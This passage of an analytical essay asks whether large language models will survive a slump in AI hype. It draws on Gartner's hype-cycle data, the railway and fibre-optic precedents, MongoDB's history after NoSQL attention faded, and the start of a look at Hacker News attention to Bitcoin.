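Low prices may be inflating the use of language models. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could buy as much as $14,000 of AI use at API prices, which are what OpenAI charges developers who connect their own software to its models. This 70-fold difference overstates the subsidy, since API prices may include a profit and few subscribers use everything they are allowed, but someone else is still covering part of the cost of the heaviest users.

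Prices have moved in both directions. In the week of Morales's article, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026), Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, and OpenAI was considering reductions. By October, The Point's *The cost of using AI is about to skyrocket* (2026) expected discounted tools to start charging by usage and doubted that people would be willing to pay. These reports are compatible, because a light user costs a company far less than a programmer who runs agents all day. Price cuts also don't prove that the subsidy is ending, since companies in a price war may sell below cost.

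Crypto had subsidies too. The trainplace writer describes companies that used venture capital to pay high yields on stablecoins, tokens tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. People who held the tokens for the yield have no reason to keep them once such payments stop, whereas chatbot users still need to write letters and fix code after a discount ends, and have to decide whether the help is worth the new price.

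Language models would probably still be worth paying for at higher prices for professional programmers. Lawson says the tools would be worth it even if costs doubled, and he compares those costs with a developer's salary. Companies facing higher bills can also switch models, and Morales reports that some are turning to Chinese and open-source ones. Anyone can download an open model and keep running it after its maker has gone out of business, so this kind of use could outlast the companies that now sell below cost.

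The argument is harder to make for casual users. Only a quarter of the users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had a paid subscription. People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so a typical user who would give up chatbots for $11 a month might pay Google's $4.99, but probably not much more.

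## The argument that a slump will be followed by wide use, and how often that has happened

Lipnickas expects enthusiasm for AI to slump but LLMs to last. The economics writer Noah Smith told The Economist in August 2024 that AI would go through an expensive build-out, a huge bust, and then a slow revival as people worked out how to use it productively. If successful technologies normally pass through a slump, falling enthusiasm is no reason to expect failure, and some technologists take it as a good sign. Anyone can roughly check this claim, because Gartner has marked real technologies on a chart of the expected pattern since 1995.

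### Gartner's curve

Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle for a single research report, a year after she joined Gartner. Clients and colleagues liked it, and it became an annual publication. By 2005, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, Gartner was issuing 68 hype cycles a year, covering more than 1,600 technologies and trends. Fenn has called the curve an observation. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes her as saying that people expect too much of a technology, find it harder than they thought, and turn against it "until somebody gets it right, often Apple".

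The curve has five phases. The innovation trigger is a breakthrough or product launch that attracts attention, often before anyone can buy something usable. Publicity and a few early successes lead to the peak of inflated expectations, although more projects fail than succeed and most companies only watch. In the trough of disillusionment, early adopters report poor performance and low returns, interest falls and some suppliers close. On the slope of enlightenment, the surviving suppliers release second and third versions, and companies learn where the technology is useful. The technology reaches the plateau of productivity when mainstream adoption starts to grow quickly.

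Researchers often explain this shape as the sum of two simpler curves, as *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) does:

$$E(t) = H(t) + M(t).$$

Here $E$ is the level of expectations at time $t$. $H$ is hype, which rises and falls in a bell shape, and $M$ is the maturity of the technology, which rises slowly in an S shape and levels off. According to *Sora is Incredible and Scary* (2024), Fenn and her Gartner colleague Mark Raskino attribute the bell to human irrationality, because people love novelty, copy one another and decide by rules of thumb. The trough appears where $H$ has collapsed and $M$ has not yet risen much. The recovery comes entirely from $M$, so anyone who draws the full curve for a technology is assuming that it will mature. If $M$ stays flat, expectations do not recover.

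Gartner is also vague about how long the process takes. Its guide to the charts gives three to five years as common, but Raskino told The Irish Times, in *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years. His example was software and methods for managing customer relationships, which appeared in the 1980s and left the cycle around 2005. A forecast of recovery is very hard to refute when its deadline could be anywhere from three to 30 years away. The guide calls the hype cycle "an objective map", although a notice at the foot of the same page describes Gartner's publications as opinions.

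### Where Gartner has placed generative AI

Generative AI, the family of programs that produce text, images or video, includes LLMs. Gartner put it on its Hype Cycle charts for emerging technologies at the start of the decade but dropped it from the 2022 edition, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025). ChatGPT came out that November, and generative AI was back near the top of the curve in 2023.

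Gartner judged in a June 2024 report that generative AI had passed the peak of the hype cycle, "although hype about it continues" (quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting ‘Trough of Disillusionment’*). Gartner (2024) said the same in August, explaining that businesses were turning from excitement about the models to profitable uses. By August 2025 generative AI was in the trough of disillusionment. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that many projects were stalling and that only 43% of organisations thought their data was ready for AI.

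Gartner's 2026 documents differ on how far AI has moved through the hype cycle. In January, Gartner placed AI as a whole in the trough. In May, according to Hwang, a reporter at the Korean site Digital Today, it assessed 30 generative AI technologies and found none on the plateau, but it put applications such as coding assistants on the slope and judged that more than half of their target markets had adopted them. By July, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) called LLMs the most mature technology on the chart and predicted that chatbots and other applications would reach the plateau soon.

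Part of the confusion is about what counts as one technology. In the same month that BigDATAwire reported that generative AI was in the trough, Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak, and most of those agents run on LLMs. *Sora is Incredible and Scary* raises the same question about OpenAI's video generator, which might have its own peak and crash or be one event in the larger cycle of generative AI. If analysts can start a new curve for each newly named product, they will always find products at both the peak and the trough.

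The May assessment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that wide use follows a slump, because a product that more than half of its market has adopted is already in wide use. Adoption of LLMs grew while Gartner's measure of expectations was falling, so the open question is whether people will keep using them, which the curve doesn't cover.

### Track and fibre

People who argue that wide use will follow a slump usually cite railways and the internet. The Economist describes both in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). In the 1840s, British investors, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, poured money into railway shares, which then crashed. Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line at the height of the mania. Companies never built roughly a third of it, but they built much of the rest with the money they had raised, and the country ended up with a railway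 network. In the 1990s, telecoms companies spent billions on fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that had not yet arrived. The crash ruined many of them, but the cable remained in place.

A company's bankruptcy can help the people who later use what it built. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt in 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. A Singaporean company then bought about 60% of it for $250 million. An owner who paid that little can charge far less for capacity than one who has to recover the original cost, so the first investors' losses in effect subsidized everyone who later sent data across the ocean.

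This mechanism requires that the assets outlast the crash and that later users need them. Railway track and buried fibre last for decades, and engineers can raise a cable's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends. Chips are the largest cost of an AI data centre. Owners typically write them off over about five or six years, and newer chips do much more work for the same electricity. If demand took ten years to recover from a crash, as in Raskino's longer cycles, most of today's chips would be scrap by then. The buildings and grid connections would still be useful, as they were to the crypto miners that moved into AI.

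Gartner (2026) estimates that if AI providers keep spending at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be at risk of being written down by the end of 2030. Owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover the announced spending, the financing costs and a 12% return. A data centre can still operate after a write-down, and a new owner could run it cheaply. But its machines would have only a few useful years left, whereas the buyers of Global Crossing got cables with decades left.

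Open models may be a closer equivalent to the cable, because they don't wear out and people can go on using them after their makers fail. Newer models may make them obsolete, though.

Both precedents also differ from Gartner's trough, which is supposed to begin when early users are disappointed. The number of railway passengers kept growing through the crash of the 1840s, as did the number of people online after 2000, so only investment slumped. The precedents support the claim that use can survive an investment crash, but they are weak evidence that people will return to a technology that disappointed them.

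### How often the whole path happens

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's old charts after finding no useful review by anyone else. Technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming became commonplace, emergent computing disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which looked almost finished, took decades longer.

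More than 200 technologies appeared on the emerging-technologies chart over the years Mullany examined, more than 50 of them in only one edition. He judged that about a fifth of those Gartner followed for several years had become obsolete before they achieved any mainstream success. Only a handful entered early and moved along the curve roughly as Gartner describes. Others remained far from the plateau year after year. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* quotes Mullany's remark that quantum computing was more than a decade away in 2000 and probably still was in 2016.

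The Economist extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and some calculations of its own. It concluded that the full cycle is rare, with perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies going from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide use. Six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not recover. Cloud computing grew more or less steadily into a success, without a boom or bust, and solar power seems to be doing the same. Others, such as home 3D printers, went from boom to bust and have not recovered so far.

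The two figures together imply a third. Take 100 technologies, of which 20 complete the path. If 40% of those that enter the trough recover, the number that entered is

$$\frac{20}{0.4} = 50.$$

If a fifth of technologies slump and then reach wide use, and 40% of those that slump recover, then 50 of every 100 technologies slump, and 20 of those recover. The other 50 never slump. This calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same set of technologies, and that every technology that recovers counts as having completed the path to wide use. The Economist doesn't state either assumption, and its figure of "perhaps a fifth" is loose. If 15 technologies completed the path instead of 20, about 38 would have slumped, and if 25 did, about 63.

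Of the 50 technologies that slumped, 40% succeeded, so a slump is a better sign than no slump only if fewer than 20 of the other 50 succeeded. The Economist says only that "lots" of technologies become widely used without the rollercoaster ride. If more than 20 of the other 50 did, a technology in the trough has worse prospects than one that avoided it, and the technologists who welcome a slump are wrong to treat it as a good sign.

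These rates are uncertain for several reasons. Analysts decide where each technology goes on the curve, and two readers of the charts can disagree about what happened to it. Mullany counted cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that had moved fairly predictably along the curve, whereas The Economist uses cloud computing as an example of a technology that skipped the curve and 3D printing at home as one that never recovered. Technologies are also renamed. In 2025 Gartner replaced "autonomous agents" and "multiagent systems" with "AI agents", which a reader could count either as two technologies disappearing and a new one appearing, or as one technology surviving. Finally, a technology that entered the trough three years ago may still recover, so counting it as a failure could make recovery look rarer than it is.

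In the talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a Gartner analyst says that some technologies enter the trough and never come out, and expects this to happen to parts of AI. The talk also describes the trough as the place where people work out how to make a technology useful, but The Economist estimates that most technologies that enter it never leave.

The Economist also applied its findings to AI, but that part has held up less well. It noted that AI had gone through excitement in the 1960s and slumps in the 1970s and 1990s without ever reaching the last phase of the hype cycle, and suggested that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI than the cycle. It also pointed out that only 4.8% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in 2024. That share has since risen far above both figures. The base rates don't depend on The Economist's judgment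 of AI, but the later rise shows that a slight fall in one series over a few months is a poor reason to place a technology in the trough.

### Whether social dynamics alone can produce the curve

Treating Gartner's hype cycle as the sum of two curves means that people cause the peak and the technology causes the recovery. In *Mirage of maturity* (2026), Tomoya Akiyama, Yin Long and Yoshikuni Yoshida dispute this explanation of the recovery. They argue that social processes alone can make expectations rise, fall and recover in a pattern indistinguishable from Gartner's, including the slope of enlightenment, whether or not the technology matures or spreads.

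A toy example, far simpler than a research model, makes this less surprising. Suppose a technology is worth 100 on some scale and never improves. Each month, people's average expectation $E$ continues 80% of the previous month's movement, because they follow one another, and also closes 20% of the gap to the true value, because some of them have tried the product:

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + 0.8\,(E_t - E_{t-1}) + 0.2\,(100 - E_t).$$

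If expectations start at zero, they reach 100 in the fourth month and overshoot to about 148 in the sixth. Because people follow the fall as they followed the rise, expectations then drop past 100 to about 77 in the thirteenth month. They return to 100 by the seventeenth month and settle there after some smaller swings. An observer who saw only the expectations would report a peak, a trough and a slope of enlightenment, and might well credit the recovery to a better second version, although the product had not changed. If the technology were worth only 10, the curve would have the same shape at a tenth of the height.

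The earlier *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) separated hype from technical maturity, as Gartner does, and simulated only the people. In its model, people influence one another, so unmet expectations quickly lead to collective disillusionment. Akiyama and colleagues extend this social explanation to the recovery.

*Modeling Hype* (2026) uses system dynamics to simulate how expectations, adoption and the technology itself affect one another. In the model, people adjust their expectations to the performance they perceive, and media attention amplifies those expectations until they exceed what the technology can do. Disappointment slows adoption for a time. But adoption also funds reinvestment, and expectations recover because the technology improves. The depth and timing of the trough depend strongly on how responsive the media are, how slowly people revise their expectations and how fast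 developers learn.

If *Modeling Hype* is right, a recovery should come with measurable improvements in the product, and slower progress should mean a longer trough. If Akiyama and colleagues are right, the mood can recover without any improvement, so favorable press coverage in 2028 would be weak evidence that LLMs had found lasting uses. Neither model shows how often real technologies follow the curve, since a simulation can establish only that a mechanism is possible, and work to calibrate *Modeling Hype* with evidence from industry is still under way. LLMs also fit neither model easily, because the product has improved quickly throughout the supposed trough while trust in it has fallen.

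### Choosing the cases to compare

To estimate how often a slump is followed by wide use, a forecaster has to choose which past technologies to count. This set is the reference class, and the share of its members with a given outcome is the base rate. The base rate can vary greatly with the class chosen, and LLMs belong to several classes.

Judging what follows a slump from railways and the internet alone invites survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that people remember because they succeeded. People know that the internet survived a crash because they still use it, but few outside computer science remember the Semantic Web, a plan from around 2000 to mark up web pages so that software agents could understand them and act for their users. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether the Semantic Web was a forgotten wave of AI. Someone who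 lists past technologies from memory will include cases like the internet and leave out cases like the Semantic Web, and will conclude that slumps usually end well.

Gartner's charts reduce this bias because analysts drew them up before anyone knew the results. A technology in the trough on these charts has roughly a 40% chance of recovering. But Gartner profiles more than 2,000 technologies a year and picked 25 for its 2024 emerging-technologies chart, so the sample favours technologies that were attracting attention and leaves out successes that nobody was talking about. It also gives equal weight to broad categories, such as brain-computer interfaces, and narrow tools, such as a new style of database query. The only possible outcomes are recovery and no recovery, so there is no category for a product like the database MongoDB, which stopped being exciting but kept its customers.

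People who say that AI is crypto again are comparing it with a group of technologies that has a much worse record, including business blockchains, the token sales of 2017, NFTs and plots of virtual land. Most of these faded, and the main survivors are Bitcoin itself and stablecoins. ACT Wiki's *Gartner Hype Cycle* reprints a remark from a magazine for corporate treasurers in which Paul Bramwell of the software company Trovata lists blockchain, the metaverse and robotic process automation as technologies that reached the peak, fell into the trough and never won mainstream adoption. Robotic process automation, which is software that imitates repetitive office work on a screen, is an odd inclusion because its best-known vendor, UiPath, still takes in more than $1 billion a year. The record of which technologies failed therefore depends partly on opinion, as Gartner's does.

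The list of crypto products also provides less evidence than its length suggests. Business blockchains, token sales and NFTs rose and fell partly because the same investors were excited by the same rising prices, and ten products that depend on one market are closer to one observation than to ten. The main reason to group LLMs with them is that the same people promoted both. A reason to leave LLMs out is that people buy them to use, whereas they often bought crypto products to resell.

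Optimists prefer to compare large language models with general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions that many industries adopt, that keep improving, and that lead their users to further inventions. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and the computer. Economists apply the term after a technology has spread, so the class's 100% success rate reflects survivorship bias. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to do for the economy what electricity had done. It now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity and is not usually listed as a general-purpose technology.

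A fairer reference class would contain every technology that well-informed people expected, at the time, to transform the whole economy, but no one has compiled such a list. We can still learn something about timing from the technologies that succeeded. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took over only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt factories around them. Electricity's effect on productivity was disappointing for decades, but people never stopped adopting it, so its history doesn't fit the pattern of a peak and a trough.

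The choice of class matters most to someone who has little other evidence. Suppose one forecaster starts from Gartner's list, at 40%, and another from crypto products, at an assumed 5%. Both then learn something about LLMs that is ten times as common among technologies that last as among those that don't, such as that people keep using them every week after the free trials end. That multiplies each forecaster's odds by ten, raising the first to 87% and the second to 34%, so they still disagree about which outcome is more likely. If the evidence were a hundred times as common, they would be at 99% and 84%. Someone who started at 100%, from the list of general-purpose technologies, would stay there whatever the evidence was.

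## NoSQL databases: what happened after attention fell

Programmers were most excited about NoSQL databases between about 2009 and 2013. That is long enough ago to make NoSQL a good test of whether falling attention means falling use.

### One customer stored in two ways

An online shop using a relational database would keep its customers, its orders and the items in each order in three linked tables. The customers table lists Ana Ruiz as customer 17. The orders table lists orders 123 and 456, both with customer number 17. The items table lists a kettle and a mug under order 123, and another kettle under order 456. To show Ana her past orders, the database matches these numbers across the tables, an operation called a join.

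A document database such as MongoDB can hold the same information in one record, usually in JSON, a text format that web programs use to exchange data:

```
{ "name": "Ana Ruiz",
  "orders": [ { "id": 123, "items": ["kettle", "mug"] },
              { "id": 456, "items": ["kettle"] } ] }
```

The shop's program gets everything it needs by reading this record once. The record also resembles the objects in the programmers' code, so they write less code to translate between the two. Someone can add a birthday to Ana's record without changing any other customer's. And since everything about Ana is on one machine, the shop can spread its customers over a hundred machines without joining tables across a network.

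This arrangement also has drawbacks. The word "kettle" now occurs twice, and in a real shop it would occur thousands of times, so renaming the product means finding and changing every copy. Counting the kettles sold means going through every customer's record. The database researchers Stonebraker and Pavlo point out in *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around* (2024) that nested records are not always faster than joins, and that programs come to depend on how the data was originally arranged. They trace these objections back to the 1970s and regard document databases as essentially a repeat of the object-oriented databases of the 1980s and the XML databases of the 1990s.

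Most NoSQL databases also gave up strict transactions. When Ana buys a kettle, the shop has to add an order and subtract one from its stock. Without a transaction, if a machine fails between the two steps, the shop still counts the sold kettle as in stock. Many of these databases also kept copies of the data on several machines and let the copies differ for a while. This would be a problem for a bank, but it does little harm to a social network if two people briefly see different numbers of likes on a photo.

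### Why web companies wanted the trade

In June 2009 about 150 people attended the first NoSQL meet-up, at CBS Interactive in San Francisco. According to a Computerworld report that IT World Canada republished, most were web developers, and many had learned to do without Oracle's expensive relational database at startups with little cash. They copied systems that Google and Amazon had built to run on clusters of cheap computers. A Facebook engineer said that the company's new database, Cassandra, could write to a 50-gigabyte store in 0.12 milliseconds, more than 2,500 times faster than MySQL.

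A few companies had more data than a relational database could easily handle at the time. *The NoSQL Ecosystem* (abartels, 2009), a post on the programmers' site Slashdot, gave three examples: 3 terabytes for one feature of the news site Digg, 50 terabytes for searching Facebook inboxes, and 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) at eBay. Three terabytes now fit on one ordinary disk, so better hardware has removed part of the problem NoSQL was meant to solve.

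Writers disagree about how much of the movement came from need. 451 Research's *Necessity is the mother of NoSQL* attributes the vast majority of the projects to companies and individuals whose requirements existing products could not meet. Stonebraker and Pavlo, however, write that many technology companies promote engineers for building new internal systems even when existing tools would do. Taste also played a part. In *No to SQL?* (2009), Kanderi, a database administrator who had recently started supporting Java developers, was baffled by their "general aversion to understanding SQL". Google probably did need something new, but a small startup with a few gigabytes of data may have simply preferred JSON.

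NoSQL use also lagged well behind attention in 2009. Johan Oskarsson, who organised the meet-up, admitted that his employer, the music site Last.fm, still relied on conventional open-source databases. He thought NoSQL might matter to mainstream companies in a year or two.

### Headlines fell and revenue rose

In 2025 camelAI, a startup that makes AI software for analysing data, counted database names in 1.8 million Hacker News titles from 2007 to June 2025. MongoDB appeared in 242 titles in 2013 and in 96 during the last twelve months of the count, a fall of 60%. Mentions of Redshift, Amazon's database for analysing business records, fell 84% from their peak, while mentions of PostgreSQL rose. Redshift is a relational database queried in SQL, so a turn against NoSQL can't explain its decline. Title counts are a crude measure, but they leave little doubt that MongoDB generates less excitement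 than it once did.

The company that makes MongoDB became much larger over the same years. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2017), prepared before it sold shares to the public, gives revenue going back to the year to January 2015, and the results it published in March (MongoDB, 2026) give revenue for the latest full year.

| | Early figure | Latest full year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News headlines | 242 (2013) | 96 (year to June 2025) |
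| Revenue | $40.8 million (year to January 2015) | $2.46 billion (year to January 2026) |
| Net loss | $76.7 million (year to January 2015) | $71.2 million (year to January 2026) |
| Customers | over 1,700 (January 2016) | over 65,200 (January 2026) |

MongoDB's revenue grew about 60-fold in eleven years, or roughly 45% a year. Wheatley (2026) reported in *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate* that revenue was $781.7 million in the three months to October 2026. That is 19 times its revenue for the whole year to January 2015.

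The 60-fold rise in MongoDB's revenue almost certainly overstates the growth in use of its database. MongoDB also gives away a version of the database, which people had downloaded more than 30 million times by 2017. When a team moves from the free version to Atlas, the company's paid cloud service, revenue goes up although the team is using the same database as before.

Higher prices are a less likely explanation for the growth in revenue. Revenue divided by the number of customers at the end of the year was about $38,000 both in the year to January 2016 and ten years later. That average combines older customers, whose spending grew by over 20% a year in the period before the listing, with many small customers who have joined since. But revenue could not have grown as it did without tens of thousands of new paying customers, most of whom arrived after press coverage had begun to decline.

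Investment also mattered. By January 2026 MongoDB's accumulated losses were $1.9 billion, and only in the past year has it made a profit in every quarter. Investors paid for well over a decade of losses, and if they had lost interest when Hacker News users did, the database might not have lasted in its present form. Investors still expect a lot. Wheatley writes that the shares fell more than 9% after the October results because growth had slowed from 30% to 24%, although revenue had beaten analysts' forecasts.

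### What developers use and say they want

MongoDB looks weaker in developer surveys than in its accounts. Vonng (2025), a blogger who strongly favours PostgreSQL, notes that MongoDB was the database developers most wanted to use from 2017 to 2020 and had dropped to fifth by 2025. Its popularity with developers therefore peaked several years after 2013 and fell later than its press coverage did. In Stack Overflow's (2025) survey, 17.6% of respondents wanted to use MongoDB in the coming year and 46.5% wanted to use PostgreSQL. Of those who had used MongoDB in the past year, 45.7% wanted to continue, compared with 65.5% of PostgreSQL users, 43.2% of MySQL users and 32% of Oracle users.

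Vonng reads too much into the same survey when he concludes that "all databases are migrating to PostgreSQL". The chart he relies on links the databases people use to the ones they want to use next, and Stack Overflow describes MongoDB's users as wanting to work with PostgreSQL as well. Someone who plans to use both would appear on the chart without migrating. PostgreSQL use is growing, though. Pulse, a company that sells database support, reports that 55.6% of respondents used it in 2025, up from 48.7% a year earlier.

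Another common measure is DB-Engines, a monthly ranking of more than 400 databases. According to Redgate's *DB-Engines* (2026), its scores combine search interest, job advertisements, professional profiles, social media and technical discussion, so they measure attention and employment more than use. MongoDB's score rose 45%, from 267 in February 2015 to 386 in July 2026, according to the figures republished in HelloGitHub's *July 2026 Database Ranking* (2026). Over the same period, the number of Hacker News headlines about MongoDB fell sharply. The most likely reason is that MongoDB, like Gmail, became too familiar to post about, while employers kept advertising for people to maintain it.

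Downloads are a closer measure of use, though automated systems inflate them by fetching the same software repeatedly. *Database driver popularity in 2026* (2026), from a little-known site, counts downloads of drivers, the small programs that connect other software to a database. PostgreSQL drivers had the most downloads in both JavaScript and Python. MongoDB was ahead of MySQL in JavaScript, the language JSON comes from, but behind it in Python.

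Developers kept using MongoDB after they stopped talking about it, and more companies paid for it. But most developers who want to learn a new database now want a relational one.

### How SQL took in the useful ideas

Stonebraker and Pavlo explain why the relational side won that contest. They have a stake in the outcome, since Stonebraker led the research project that PostgreSQL grew out of, but most of their evidence is features anyone can look up.

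In their account, NoSQL's promoters told developers that SQL and joins were slow and that modern applications didn't need strict transactions. Vendors then abandoned both positions. By the end of the 2010s, almost every NoSQL database had a query language that resembled SQL. Cassandra replaced its original interface with one, Amazon added one to DynamoDB, and MongoDB, the last holdout, offered SQL on its cloud service in 2021. All three databases also added transactions because customers asked for them. Promoters began to say the name stood for "not only SQL".

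Relational databases also became more like NoSQL databases. The SQL standard gained a JSON data type in 2016, so a shop can now keep Ana's nested record in a table, next to ordinary columns, and query both together. Stonebraker and Pavlo expect the two kinds of database to become practically identical.

They also list MongoDB with Oracle in the 1980s and MySQL in the 2000s as inferior products that succeeded because strong marketing won them enough early users to give them time to fix their flaws. MongoDB did replace its original storage software in 2014. If they are right, the hype was one of the causes of MongoDB's lasting use, because without it the company would not have survived long enough to build a good database.

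Another of their arguments implies that MongoDB could keep its revenue after its product stopped being a good choice. Companies still run IMS, an IBM database from the late 1960s, because replacing it would be expensive and risky, although no startup would choose it today. Some of MongoDB's customers are surely in a similar position. But the difficulty of switching doesn't bring in new customers, and MongoDB (2026) reported more than 70,600 customers in September, about 5,400 more than in January.

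MapReduce ended differently. Google built it in 2003 to process its copy of the web. Programmers wrote a "map" function to extract data from each page and a "reduce" function to combine the results. To count words, for example, map listed the words on every page and reduce added them up. Yahoo developed a free version called Hadoop, several startups formed to sell it, and it became central to the "big data" boom of the early 2010s. At the time of the 2009 meet-up, Google was processing up to 20 petabytes a day with MapReduce and the related system BigTable.

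In 2014 Google announced that it no longer used MapReduce, because it needed to update its copy of the web continuously and MapReduce could only process large batches. Other companies had spent heavily on Hadoop and then found that developers struggled to fit their work into two functions. The Hadoop market collapsed, leaving the three main vendors without a viable product. One of them, Cloudera, extended the name Hadoop to its other software and built a relational database that didn't use MapReduce. Later relational databases adopted some of the engineering, including ways to spread work over many machines and recover when one fails.

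Google used MapReduce heavily, but stopped because it found something that suited the job better. That could happen to a technology at any level of public attention.

### Vector databases and blockchains

Stonebraker and Pavlo thought in 2024 that vector databases were attracting the attention NoSQL had once had. An AI model can turn text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector database stores these lists and finds the ones most similar to a given list. A search for "broken kettle" can then bring up a complaint that contains neither word.

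Relational vendors took several years to add JSON, but several had vector search less than a year after ChatGPT made LLMs mainstream. Stonebraker and Pavlo suggest that vendors may have found the use too compelling to ignore, or that the work was easy because most of them plugged in existing free software. They regard vector search as a feature that any database can have, and predicted that specialist vector databases would become unnecessary. No specialist vector database is in the top 20 of the July 2026 ranking, which is consistent with their prediction, although young products rarely rank high. MongoDB now sells vector search too.

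They see almost no value in blockchains as databases, which they call a "waning database technology fad". A blockchain is useful when nobody trusts anybody else to keep the records, which they think is rarely the case for legitimate businesses. A company that sells a house relies on a title company, and firms that trust one another can share an ordinary database. Using a blockchain instead would make their work about 100,000 times slower. Amazon looked for a compelling use for a fully decentralised database, found none, and in 2018 released a ledger that keeps tamper-evident records without decentralisation. To the researchers' knowledge, even the major cryptocurrency exchanges run on relational databases.

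This judgment is about blockchains as a place to keep business data and has little bearing on whether people will keep buying Bitcoin. Web companies built the first NoSQL databases to solve a problem they already had, while the promoters of blockchain databases started with the technology and then looked for a problem.

### The product, the claim and the ideas

People who call NoSQL a fad and people who call it a success are often talking about different things. MongoDB lasted as a product, but the prediction that databases like it would replace SQL was wrong. Relational databases adopted the useful ideas, such as nested records and easy scaling across many machines, and most developers now use them there without thinking of NoSQL.

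In February 2015, MongoDB passed PostgreSQL to take fourth place in the DB-Engines popularity ranking. Its chief executive, Dev Ittycheria, described an "irreversible trend" in which relational databases like Oracle were "no longer viable" for the applications businesses wanted (MongoDB, 2015). The company said its popularity had grown 163% in two years. Three more years at that pace would have raised its score from 267 to about 1,140, slightly above Oracle's present 1,132. After more than eleven years, MongoDB's score has reached 386, and PostgreSQL is ahead again at 687.

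Ittycheria was partly right. Oracle's score in the ranking has declined gradually since about 2013 (zatoima, 2026). But the developers who left Oracle mostly had other relational databases to move to. By 2017 MongoDB was telling investors that it combined the best of relational and non-relational databases, a much easier claim to defend. The company did very well even though its original prediction did not come true, and Ittycheria, who stepped down in 2025, is running it again as interim chief executive.

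Judging NoSQL by MongoDB also introduces survivorship bias, since people still discuss MongoDB because it succeeded. The company wrote in 2017 that other NoSQL databases had "not achieved widespread developer mindshare and marketplace adoption". It had an obvious interest in disparaging its rivals, but the record mostly supports the claim. zatoima finds that MongoDB is the only NoSQL database to have held a place in the top five.

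A fairer sample is the list of projects in Computerworld's 2009 report, since its reporter could not know which would succeed. The report names six that outsiders could adopt as open source: Hadoop, Voldemort, Dynomite, Hypertable, Cassandra and MongoDB. Two of them, MongoDB and Cassandra, are among the 20 most popular databases of July 2026. Hadoop isn't, though Hive, which lets people query Hadoop's data in SQL, is sixteenth. The other three are not on the list. Six projects is a tiny sample, and a project can be useful without being in the top 20. Still, a reader picking the future winner from that report in 2009 would probably have chosen Cassandra, which had startling speed figures, over MongoDB, which got a single sentence.

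### Which outcome would be the counterpart for LLMs

If language models follow MongoDB's course, a chatbot or coding agent would keep gaining paying customers after the press and Hacker News had moved on to another subject. The NoSQL record makes this easy to imagine, and it suggests that the grandest predictions could fail without much harm to the product. Programmers might still pay for help with their code even if Hassabis's hope of solving all disease came to nothing, just as companies bought MongoDB although it did not replace Oracle.

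If the ideas were absorbed instead, people would use LLMs inside word processors, search engines and databases, and would rarely mention them. Attention counts would miss this use. A headline about JSON in PostgreSQL doesn't add to the count for NoSQL, although it describes a use of one of NoSQL's ideas. Similarly, a headline about a better spreadsheet may not mention the model inside it. Attention to LLMs could then fall while people used them more than ever.

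Absorption into other software would affect vendors' revenue differently for LLMs. Database vendors could add JSON or vector search with their own engineers, so a customer who was satisfied with PostgreSQL's version paid MongoDB nothing. Few software companies can train a leading LLM, so most that want one in their product rent it from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which earns more as other companies build its model into their software. Open models weaken this advantage, because a software company can run one itself without paying its maker.

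Customers can leave an AI company more easily than they can leave MongoDB. A company that has built its software around MongoDB has to rewrite code and move its data to switch, which gives MongoDB years of income even from customers who would choose something else today. Chatbot users can switch in a minute, and companies with high AI bills are already trying cheaper models. So MongoDB's lasting revenue is better evidence that people will keep using LLMs in some form than that any particular AI company will keep its customers.

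## Cryptocurrency and NFTs: how attention moved with prices

MongoDB gained customers while programmers lost interest in posting about it, so attention was a poor guide to its use. Exchanges publish Bitcoin's price around the clock, so researchers can check whether attention to it rose with its use or with its price.

### A forecast from Hacker News posts

In *The only time Hacker News is this interested in Bitcoin*, the blogger James Stanley (2017) tried to forecast Bitcoin's price from the attention it received on the site. On 30 July 2017 he searched the site's archive for stories matching "bitcoin". There were too many to look through, so he kept those with more than 20 votes, counted them by month and compared the counts with a price chart. He picked out four surges. The monthly counts are not adjusted for the site's growth, so they also rise as the site grows.

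| Surge in posts | Price the month before | Price that month | Price the month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | $3 to $9 | reached its peak | $16 to $13 |
| March 2013 | $20 to $30 | $30 to $90 | $96 to $140 |
| October 2013 | $137 to $133 | $133 to $200 | $200 to $1,100 |
| July 2017 | $2,400 to $2,500 | $2,500 to $2,700 | unknown when he wrote |

About 40 posts passed the threshold in June 2011, in March 2013 and again in July 2017. Stanley gives two conflicting counts for October 2013. The 2011 surge came at the top of the market, after the price had tripled, so he took it for a reaction. Both 2013 surges came a month or two before the peak, which made him wonder whether Hacker News was an early signal.

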